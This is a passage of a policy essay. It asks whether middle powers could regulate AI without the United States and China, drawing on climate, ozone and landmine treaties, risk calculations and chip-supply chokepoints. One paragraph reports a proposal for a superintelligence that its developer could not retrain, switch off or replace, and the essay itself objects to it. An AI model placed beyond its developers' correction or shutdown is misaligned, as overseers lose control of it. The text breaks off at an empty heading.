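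In most economic models from before Kyoto's targets applied, 5 to 20 per cent of the emissions cut in countries with targets moved to countries without them. At 20 per cent, a cut of 100 tonnes in Europe would still lower world emissions by 80 tonnes. Factories are expensive to move, and some emissions, such as those from heating homes, can't move at all. A company can train an AI model in another country much more easily than it can move a factory, if it can get chips and electricity there.

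### Paris and the two largest emitters

Negotiators designed the 2015 Paris Agreement to bring in both the United States and China. Each state must legally submit a target of its choosing and report on it, but need not meet it. This allowed China to take part without accepting the obligations of a rich country. It also allowed President Barack Obama to join without Senate approval, which the Senate would almost certainly have refused. On the final day of talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets.

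Obama and President Xi Jinping had helped make the Paris Agreement possible when they announced national targets in Beijing in November 2014. Obama said the United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. American opponents of Kyoto had long objected that China would do nothing, and China had never named a peak date before. The two leaders also agreed on a formula for sharing responsibility between rich and poor countries "in light of different national circumstances", and negotiators later put those words into the Paris Agreement. China had its own reasons to burn less coal and might have set a similar goal anyway, but the announcement settled much of the argument that had divided earlier talks.

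The Paris Agreement also needed 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions to take effect, but this time the percentage was a share of global emissions. The UN's table gave China 20.1 per cent and the United States 17.9, so the remaining countries, with 62 per cent, could have brought the agreement into effect without them. The two joined together on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

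Achieving this wide membership meant accepting weak targets. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), on the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, reports that current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The least harmful path back to 1.5°C of warming would require a 45 per cent cut. Even if countries met all their pledges, they would therefore achieve at most a third of the required cut.

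The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under President Donald Trump. During the first absence, in December 2020, the remaining parties accounted for more than 81 per cent of world emissions, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 charts that show countries and sectors with the highest greenhouse gas* (2020). The United States returned in February 2021, then gave notice again in January 2025 and left a year later. In January 2026 it also announced that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

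The second departure lowered the agreement's coverage to at most 89 per cent. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that it would add about 0.1°C to the warming expected if countries met their pledges. There is little sign yet of a separate effect on American emissions. They rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025, but the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 1.3 per cent this year. It attributes the 2025 rise in coal use to expensive gas and cold weather.

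China, the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, has not followed the United States, the second-largest, out of the Paris Agreement. In September 2025, eight months after the American notice of withdrawal, Xi announced China's first target for an absolute cut in emissions, of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Many governments thought this too modest.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. A few chemical companies made nearly all of them, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

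The United States led the ozone negotiations, while several European governments wanted weaker limits. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that a global treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting American emissions alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had good reason to act whatever others did. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares these figures with later estimates for Kyoto and finds that Kyoto would have cost the United States far more than the country would have gained. On those estimates, self-interest explains the different American decisions on the two treaties fairly well.

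At least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had to ratify the Montreal Protocol before it could take effect. Any group of states with more than a third of that consumption could therefore block it, and the United States alone had almost that much. When the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, its parties accounted for over 80 per cent.

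The ozone treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that wanted to sell refrigerators abroad therefore had a strong reason to join. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992.

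The trade limits were probably not enough to persuade China and India, which had large markets of their own and could make CFCs themselves. Both refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. Because nearly every country joined, the parties rarely had to use the trade limits, and it is hard to tell how much the threat of them mattered compared with the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

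Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The treaty also survived a serious violation. Emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 began to rise after 2012, and researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Scientists in other countries could detect this violation because they could measure CFC-11 in the air, but a secret AI training run would leave no such trace.

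| Treaty | States with targets or limits | Share of the regulated activity |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | Most industrialised states, without the United States | 28–29% of fossil carbon dioxide in 2005 |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 37 states, mostly European | About 12% of fossil carbon dioxide in 2015 |
| Paris, after the second US departure | Nearly all other states, with targets they chose | At most 89% of greenhouse gases in 2025 |
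| Montreal, January 1989 | The United States, most of western Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and others | Over 80% of 1986 consumption |

If either the Kyoto or the Montreal threshold were applied to AI compute, the United States would have a veto and China would not, since a treaty could cover 90 per cent of compute without China but only 28 per cent without the United States. A coalition of middle powers would have to set a far lower threshold, or none, and accept that the treaty might bind them while most frontier AI work continued elsewhere.

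### Why partial cuts still count

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Denmark warms the world as much as a tonne from China. Each tonne Denmark cuts reduces warming by the same small amount, whatever China does. This makes cuts by only some countries worthwhile, even though they can't solve the problem by themselves.

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the UN Environment Programme's summary, reports that 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. It also reports that another 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. If the 63 countries' cuts were all carbon dioxide and lasted 50 years, they would avoid 90 billion tonnes and, roughly, 0.045°C of warming. The increases elsewhere would not cancel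 that benefit unless the cuts had caused them.

Countries that act early can also make it cheaper for others to follow. Germany's solar subsidies from 2000 created a large market for panels, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded and brought the price down. The Global Carbon Project now finds that half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil carbon dioxide emissions, almost twice as many as in the previous decade. Kyoto's members helped start this change, which has reached countries that never accepted a Kyoto target.

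A middle-power AI treaty could bring a similar benefit if it paid for safety methods that American and Chinese laboratories then adopted. Its limits on training would be harder to justify this way if one laboratory outside the treaty could cause a disaster on its own, as advocates of a superintelligence ban fear.

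## What would an AI treaty without the United States and China cover?

An AI treaty without the United States and China could cover at most about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute and very few of the laboratories most likely to build a catastrophically dangerous system. It would do little to prevent a disaster that a single developer could cause. It could do much more to reduce harms such as those from faulty medical software, because a state that controls such harms protects its own residents even if other states do nothing.

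### How separate efforts combine

Comparisons between AI and mines, warheads or emissions tend to confuse how many states engage in an activity with how their separate contributions combine to cause harm.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways people's efforts can combine into a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Let x₁ to xₙ be the efforts of n people, and X the protection they all receive.

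- **Summation:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every effort adds something, as when many households each cut the smoke they put into the same air.
- **Weakest link:** X is the smallest of the efforts. A dyke around an island protects people only up to the height of its lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** X is the largest of the efforts. If several teams look for a vaccine, one success is enough.

People usually provide too little of a public good because they can enjoy what others provide. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is milder under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on others to do the work, and worse under the best-shot rule, where everyone can. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and strongly confirmed them.

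The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to states in the book *Why Cooperate?*. In Barrett's scheme, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, and diverting an asteroid needs only one capable country. Barrett puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category, mutual restraint, where safety depends on states not doing something.

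Harm from landmines and greenhouse gases mostly follows the summation rule. Protection from a catastrophic AI system would be closer to the weakest-link rule, because one developer could cause the disaster even if all the others were careful. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that this developer might have good intentions.

Hirshleifer's result, which suggests that people cooperate best when each depends on all the others, may not carry over to AI. It applies to people who want the protection more than what they must give up for it. A laboratory that believes it can build powerful AI safely, or that a rival will build it anyway, may not see the choice that way. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone else also has little reason to take more care than the least careful developer. France would gain little from stricter precautions if those in California and Hangzhou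 stayed weak.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty states have one frontier developer each, and that each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If eighteen of the states join a halt, two developers remain and the risk falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, so the treaty would remove most of the danger without the last two states.

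Now suppose there are only five such developers, all in two states that stay out. The risk is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent before the treaty, and it stays the same even if every other state signs.

An AI treaty without the United States and China fails because the frontier developers are in those two countries. It would fail even if the risk depended on the sum of all states' efforts, since its members have no frontier development to give up. When an activity is spread across many states, the willing ones can do a lot of good by limiting it, even if a single developer could cause the disaster.

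The way harm combines matters more when a treaty covers a moderate share of the activity. If ten of the twenty states joined, the risk would fall from 88 to 65 per cent, a reduction of only about a quarter, because each developer is assumed to be very dangerous. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the same ten states could cut the total risk nearly in half, from 18 to just under 10 per cent. People who think that any one laboratory is unlikely to cause a catastrophe therefore have more reason to value a partial treaty. Campaigners who want middle powers to ban superintelligence first have less reason to do so, since they generally think the risk from each developer is high.

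The real distribution is closer to the example with five developers, but other states have some laboratories. Suppose a sixth developer, also with a 10 per cent risk, works in a state that joins the treaty. The treaty would lower the total risk from 47 to 41 per cent. But a developer well behind the frontier is presumably less dangerous. If its risk were 1 per cent, halting it would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

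### Displacement and linked risks

These calculations assume that halting one developer does not make the others more dangerous. In practice, if a laboratory in Paris closed, its researchers might move to California and speed up the work there. If a treaty halted eighteen of twenty developers, the risk from each of the remaining two would have to rise from 10 to 65 per cent to cancel the treaty's benefit. If it halted only one of six, a rise from 10 to 12 per cent for each of the other five would be enough.

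| Invented case, with a 10% risk from each developer | No treaty | Treaty without displacement | Treaty, with the remaining developers' risk at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 developers in 20 states, 18 of which join | 88% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 developers in non-parties and 1 in a member state | 47% | 41% | 47% |
| 5 developers in non-parties and none in member states | 41% | 41% | Nothing to displace |

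Large displacement seems unlikely because the middle powers have so little to displace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments this year, much of it for AI. The European Union hopes to put about 30 billion euros of public and private money into its planned AI "gigafactories". If all that money went to California instead, it would add about 5 per cent to one year of the five companies' spending. Researchers are a greater concern, because nearly a third of the leading ones worked outside the United States and China in 2022 and they can move more easily than a data centre.

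The assumption that each developer's risk is independent is more doubtful. Frontier laboratories use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may share the same dangerous mistake. In an extreme case, there might be a 10 per cent chance that the common method leads to disaster for anyone who uses it, and no risk otherwise. The total risk would then be 10 per cent with either twenty developers or one, so a halt by nineteen of the twenty states would not reduce it. Real risks are probably linked to some degree, so the fall from 88 to 19 per cent overstates how much the broad coalition would reduce the risk.

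Rivalry also links the risks, but in a way that could help a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour international agreements partly because competition could lead states to neglect safety. If eighteen of twenty developers stopped, the last two might feel less hurried and take more care. A halt in France or South Korea would hardly have this effect today, because the American laboratories worry mainly about each other and China.

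### Critical states

A treaty can also work by changing what governments consider acceptable. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how international norms spread, using the new mine ban as one example. In their account, campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, often because their leaders want approval at home and abroad. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone questions it.

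Finnemore and Sikkink observed that a norm rarely reaches its turning point before about a third of states have adopted it. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a mine ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December. A third of the United Nations' members today is 65 states, and a middle-power AI treaty could plausibly get that many signatures.

However, they also thought it mattered which states these were. A state is critical if a norm cannot achieve its substantive aim without it. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the mine ban. France and Britain made them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have persuaded others. The United States refused to join, yet the norm still spread, so a norm can succeed without the support of every critical state.

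An AI treaty can tolerate far fewer refusals than the mine ban could. The mine campaign could lose the United States and still gain dozens of other producers. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophic AI system, the United States and China are the critical states, and no other country can replace either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore give both the first seats on its governing council. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a state can be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was for the mine ban under Nelson Mandela. Canada or Japan might have similar standing on AI. Their support could persuade undecided governments to sign, but it would not stop a company in California from training a model.

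Recent talks on autonomous weapons suggest that support from a third of states is not enough. During a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted about half of the world's states as supporters, but the conference failed to start treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that delegates settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

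Procedure explains part of this failure. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) found in September that 70 parties to the weapons convention, a majority, wanted to start negotiations. But all 128 parties must agree, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The supporters could still write a treaty outside the convention, as the mine campaigners did, though some might be less willing to sign a ban than to speak in favour of one.

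### Harms that add up locally

Many AI harms are more like landmines than superintelligence is, because removing each faulty system prevents some injuries whatever other countries do. If a welfare office's software wrongly cuts off payments, the victims live in the same country, and replacing the software helps them. The same is true of hospital software that misses tumours and arrests based on mistaken face recognition. These benefits add up as more states join. It also matters little who developed the model, since a German hospital that uses an American system must still obey German law.

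Fraud and fake sexual images cross borders easily. Treaty members can prosecute offenders at home, but offenders in countries outside the treaty can reach the same victims. Members' efforts would still reduce the number of victims, much as partial cuts in emissions reduce warming.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain from act to victim is short. A ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of children comes close to meeting both conditions. The case against superintelligence fits them less well, because superintelligence has no victims yet and the case depends on a long argument about what future systems might do.

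A treaty on local harms already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

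The convention would not limit frontier AI much even if the United States ratified it. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It also lets each member choose how to deal with private companies. The European Union declared that it would use its existing AI Act to apply the convention to companies that sell or use AI systems in its territory. Norway also promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

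By October 2026, two years after the AI convention opened for signature, only the European Union had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states, which do not include the European Union. The other signatories could therefore have brought it into force without the United States or China, but they had not. The absence of the two leaders is evidently not the only obstacle to middle-power treaties on AI.

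### What else members could regulate

A treaty could limit its members' own frontier projects. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, according to Brookings, while the AI Index lists five. In Japan, a consortium called Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to develop models for robots and industry. Members could require safety tests for such projects or cap the size of their training runs.

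Such a cap would do more to prevent future risks than to reduce present ones. In the invented example with five developers in two states, adding five more elsewhere would raise the risk from 41 to 65 per cent. A treaty that kept those five from starting would be well worth having, but the middle powers would have to give up a capacity that the two leaders kept. Brookings recommends nearly the opposite, arguing that these countries need more AI capacity of their own to avoid becoming subordinate to American or Chinese suppliers.

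Military use is a more promising subject, because many armies use AI whether or not their countries train frontier models. The best test so far is a series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands began in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the first summit, but only the United States endorsed the one from the second, in 2024. Neither endorsed the declaration from the third, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

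Other countries' support for the declaration fell as well. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended but 40 had endorsed the document by late February, compared with more than 60 in 2024. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. According to a Reuters story in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several people at the summit said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. A great power can therefore weaken a coalition through its tensions with potential members as well as by not joining.

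The absence of the United States and China did not lead to a bolder text. The A Coruña declaration is not binding, and RSIS finds that it omits three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that the summits had set up. One of the omitted recommendations was a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and Pakistan, which endorsed the declaration, have nuclear weapons, so they also had a reason to avoid the subject.

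Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless think the middle powers would be mistaken to wait. These countries created the summits, and their armies need practical advice on using AI safely, which they can share with each other without the United States or China. This is a good argument for cooperating on training and testing, but a weaker one for banning particular weapons, since a member that expected to fight a country outside the treaty would worry about the same disadvantage that led Finland to leave the mine ban.

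Members could also agree to let their courts hear liability claims against any company whose AI system injured people in a member state, and to enforce each other's judgments. An American developer with offices or bank accounts in Germany would then have a reason to take more care with products it sold there. But a company with no property in any member state could ignore a judgment, and the threat of damages would do little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts.

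GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a standard definition of a critical AI incident. The definition would cover the unauthorised copying of a model's parameters out of a laboratory, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and a significant loss of control. Developers would have about 72 hours to report an incident. The proposal is meant for the United States and China, but other states could adopt it by treaty for companies that operate in their territory. The United Kingdom, for example, could require reports from Google DeepMind's staff in London. Treaty members would still probably miss many failures of unreleased models in American and Chinese laboratories, which may be the most important to know about.

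Shared definitions would be useful even without limits. The training thresholds in existing treaty proposals differ by a factor of ten thousand, and future negotiators would save time if other states had already agreed on how to measure a training run. Barrett treats common standards as a coordination problem, in which little enforcement is needed once enough states use the same standard. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the standard those companies already use could easily prevail over one written by other governments.

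Safety research at least partly follows the best-shot rule, because one good method could help every developer willing to use it. Hirshleifer's theory implies that states will underfund such work, since each can wait for another to pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect companies to underinvest too, because they bear the cost of safety measures but cannot capture the full benefit. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) wants middle powers to build shared systems for evaluating AI, and suggests CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for pooling their money and equipment.

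A joint laboratory would not need permission from the United States or China, and it could make catastrophe less likely even if neither country signed anything. But it would need access to advanced models. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities, and that developing them may also make AI more powerful. Capri therefore wants the middle powers to work directly with American AI companies and to keep trying to bring in the United States and China.

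### Could stigma influence American and Chinese developers?

The strongest precedent for stigma is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, even against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts suggests that a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence if every state able to build it understood the danger.

Companies may also be easier to shame than armies, because AI developers sell to the public and compete for a small number of skilled researchers, many of whom come from countries that might join a treaty. If 65 governments had condemned the attempt to build superintelligence, some of those researchers might refuse to take part. Opinion in China may be less fixed than official statements suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, finds that Chinese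 officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but that people in technology and policy have been sceptical rather than dismissive, much like their American counterparts.

However, the nuclear taboo is a poor guide to what outside pressure could achieve. It prohibits using nuclear weapons, which everyone would notice, but nine states still have them and the 2017 ban has not led any of them to disarm. The nuclear powers also had their own reason for restraint, since using a weapon could bring retaliation or encourage others to do the same. AI Impacts has in mind a treaty among the states able to develop superintelligence, so its argument supports an understanding between the United States and China more than a campaign by everyone else.

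Frontier AI is also harder to stigmatise than a weapon because so many people find it useful. A customer who relies on a model at work may not object when its developer trains a better one. Governments can also oppose such a treaty. Brookings describes a draft American letter, reported by Reuters, telling partners in a US-led supply-chain initiative that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also apply to a middle-power treaty. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it.

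Stigma probably has a better chance of ending particular practices than of ending frontier AI as a whole. A company can stay in business if it releases models only after outside safety tests. Similarly, the United States stopped exporting landmines in 1992 but still has about 3 million of them.

Even a successful norm may take too long to form. Finnemore and Sikkink found that more than eighty years passed between the first campaign for women's suffrage and the norm's rapid spread between countries. Countries signed a landmine treaty only five years after the campaign for it was founded, but mines had been injuring people for decades by then.

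## Can other states use chips and markets to reach the two leaders?

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, but neither country can make the best AI chips alone. The chips come mainly from Taiwanese factories, which use Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory. A treaty without the two leaders could therefore still slow frontier AI development if its members stopped supplying this hardware. The two leaders would probably need several years to replace it. The greater difficulty is political, because the suppliers earn much of their income from the two leaders and some of their governments depend on American protection.

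The states that drafted the mine ban had no comparable leverage. Armed groups can make an antipersonnel mine in a workshop, so withholding parts would not have stopped Russia or China from making mines. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits are the nearest precedent, but China and India could make the restricted goods themselves.

### Who makes AI chips

The supply of AI chips has several chokepoints, steps that very few firms or states can perform.

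American companies dominate chip design, the first stage of production. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Engineers lay out these chips with specialised software, which Deloitte expected to become a further chokepoint by 2026. The United States has already cut off China's access to this software, as Liu notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026). Britain plays a smaller part through Arm, which licenses designs for the ordinary processors that work alongside AI chips, though the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm.

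Lithography machines then use light to print the chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that use it. These machines need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese factories rely on ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, some of which the Netherlands has restricted since 2023.

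Lithography would take the longest to replace. ASML and its partners spent about two decades turning EUV from a research project into a machine that factories could use every day. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names lithography equipment and memory as the main bottlenecks in China's own chip industry.

Chip fabrication is mostly Taiwanese. According to Counterpoint Research, in the third quarter of 2026 TSMC had 75 per cent of the market for making chips that other companies design, Samsung had 6 per cent, and SMIC, the largest Chinese company in this market, had 5 per cent. These figures include ordinary chips and exclude manufacturers that mainly make their own, such as Intel. A 2023 American government paper, cited by ITIF (2025), put Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex processors at 92 per cent. The United States had no such capacity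 in 2022.

Alternatives to TSMC's Taiwanese factories are appearing. Intel and Samsung released chips made with their newest "2-nanometre" processes in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC plans six factories in Arizona, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that only one is operating. That factory took more than three years from the start of construction to reach regular production, so the United States could not quickly replace Taiwan.

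AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 per cent of this market, and the American company Micron had 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Samsung's share had more than doubled in a year, so an established producer can expand quickly. But if both South Korean companies stopped selling, Micron would have to replace more than four times its own output. CXMT, a Chinese company, has 10 per cent of the wider memory market but is not listed in the figures for high-bandwidth memory.

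Japan and Germany supply many of the materials. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings needed for lithography. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of China's silicon, even though China is the largest source of the raw material.

| Step | Main suppliers outside the two leaders | Their share | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None on sale |
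| Making chips for other companies, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% | Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Just over 80% | Micron (United States) |

The supply of EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and contract chipmaking is even more concentrated than AI compute. The effective number of holders, N, counted by the supplier's nationality, is 1 for EUV machines and about 1.4 for high-bandwidth memory. For contract chipmaking it is between 1.3 and 1.6, depending on where the smallest companies are. For AI compute, counted by location, N is 1.8 to 1.9. A supply cut-off would therefore have its own critical states. It could succeed without Brazil or Canada, but it would be much weaker without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

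### A plan to put pressure on both leaders

The proposal *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* would use trade to bring the United States and China into a treaty they had not agreed to join. It builds on the same group's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that access to advanced AI will largely decide which states have power, and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. Middle powers could then do little except ally with one superpower and hope it respected their independence, a strategy the group calls the "Vassal's Wager".

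Under the proposal, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A state could avoid these restrictions by accepting inspections of its AI development. The proposers suggest that the inspections follow the rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Members would also agree in advance on which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and on the penalty for each. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so a superpower would know what to expect and could not direct all its retaliation at a single member. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of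 self-defence.

The trade measures have a fairly sound legal basis, because governments may generally control exports for security reasons. The claim to self-defence is much weaker. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and few governments would accept that training a model counts as one. The United States and China could also veto Security Council approval.

The proposers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, since outsiders would lose more trade. Eventually, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining and leaving it isolated. This is the most original part of the plan, because it would use US-Chinese rivalry to enlarge the treaty. It would work only if the coalition were so big that losing its trade mattered more to a superpower than the lead it hoped to gain.

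### What the 20 per cent threshold measures

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. Until then, members would not have to bear the burden of confronting the superpowers. The proposers chose thresholds high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers but low enough to reach without them.

The European Union and India together could meet both conditions without any other state. On International Monetary Fund and UN estimates for 2025, the European Union has about 18 per cent of world GDP and India 3.5 per cent, or just under 22 per cent together. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people and the European Union 5.5 per cent, or about 23 per cent together. The margin on GDP is small, and if Germany stayed out, their share would fall to about 17 per cent.

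| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| European Union, Japan, United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea | 29% | 9% | No |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany | 11% | 4% | No |

Population is the harder condition for the rich democracies usually called middle powers to meet. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, counts 14 larger OECD members besides the United States. Together they have 844 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. A coalition would need India or several other large developing countries, which may want more access to AI rather than less.

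The threshold also does not depend on AI activity. If it required 20 per cent of AI compute, as Kyoto's required a share of emissions, the countries outside the United States and China would fall just short with their 18 per cent.

An economic threshold makes some sense for a treaty that relies on trade penalties, but GDP is a poor measure of control over chips. A coalition of the European Union and India would include ASML but neither TSMC nor the South Korean memory makers. The five places with the most important chokepoints would fall far short of both conditions, even though they could do more than that coalition to slow frontier AI. A better rule might require states with a set share of advanced chipmaking and memory to join before export restrictions began.

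Taiwan would be hard to include under any rule. Most states do not recognise it as a country, and China objects when it joins international agreements. A coalition could let Taiwan take part as a separate trading territory, as the World Trade Organization does, or rely on it to adopt the same restrictions in its own law.

### Trading chips for access

Middle powers could also use the same chokepoints to bargain for a share in frontier AI. Chatham House recommends that countries with suitable industries specialise until they become indispensable to others. Liu wants groups of countries to combine such strengths, so that each depends on the others and a superpower would harm its own interests by coercing any of them.

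Forethought, a research organisation, goes much further. It thinks American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence, which could leave the United States economically and militarily dominant. But the United States needs chips and allies to stay ahead of China. Forethought therefore wants Britain, other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep supporting the United States in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armies comparable access.

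The bargain depends on the middle powers having an alternative to the United States. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. It also suggests less hostile ways to gain influence, such as hosting secure data centres for American developers, buying large stakes in those companies, and using their models so widely that cutting off a country would be expensive. Much later, allies might demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

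Forethought's second aim is for middle powers to insist on a binding assurance that any superintelligence will be designed to refuse to help the United States or China attack them or interfere in their affairs. Forethought itself raises serious objections to this. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it, which would mean permanently handing some political and military power to an AI. Other states could not verify such an arrangement by inspecting one training run, and they would have less to bargain with as the American lead grew.

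These proposals would use the same chips for nearly opposite purposes. The superintelligence ban would withhold chips from both leaders to stop development, while Forethought's plan would keep supplying the United States as long as it shared the results. Taiwan could not credibly make both threats at once. Forethought thinks stronger middle powers could press for a pause, but expects the United States to refuse if its leaders think the risk of losing control is low.

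The trade for access is the easier of the two to imagine, because each side would get something it already wants. But it would do little to limit frontier AI and might speed it up. Forethought acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could lead someone to build it sooner.

### Access to consumer markets

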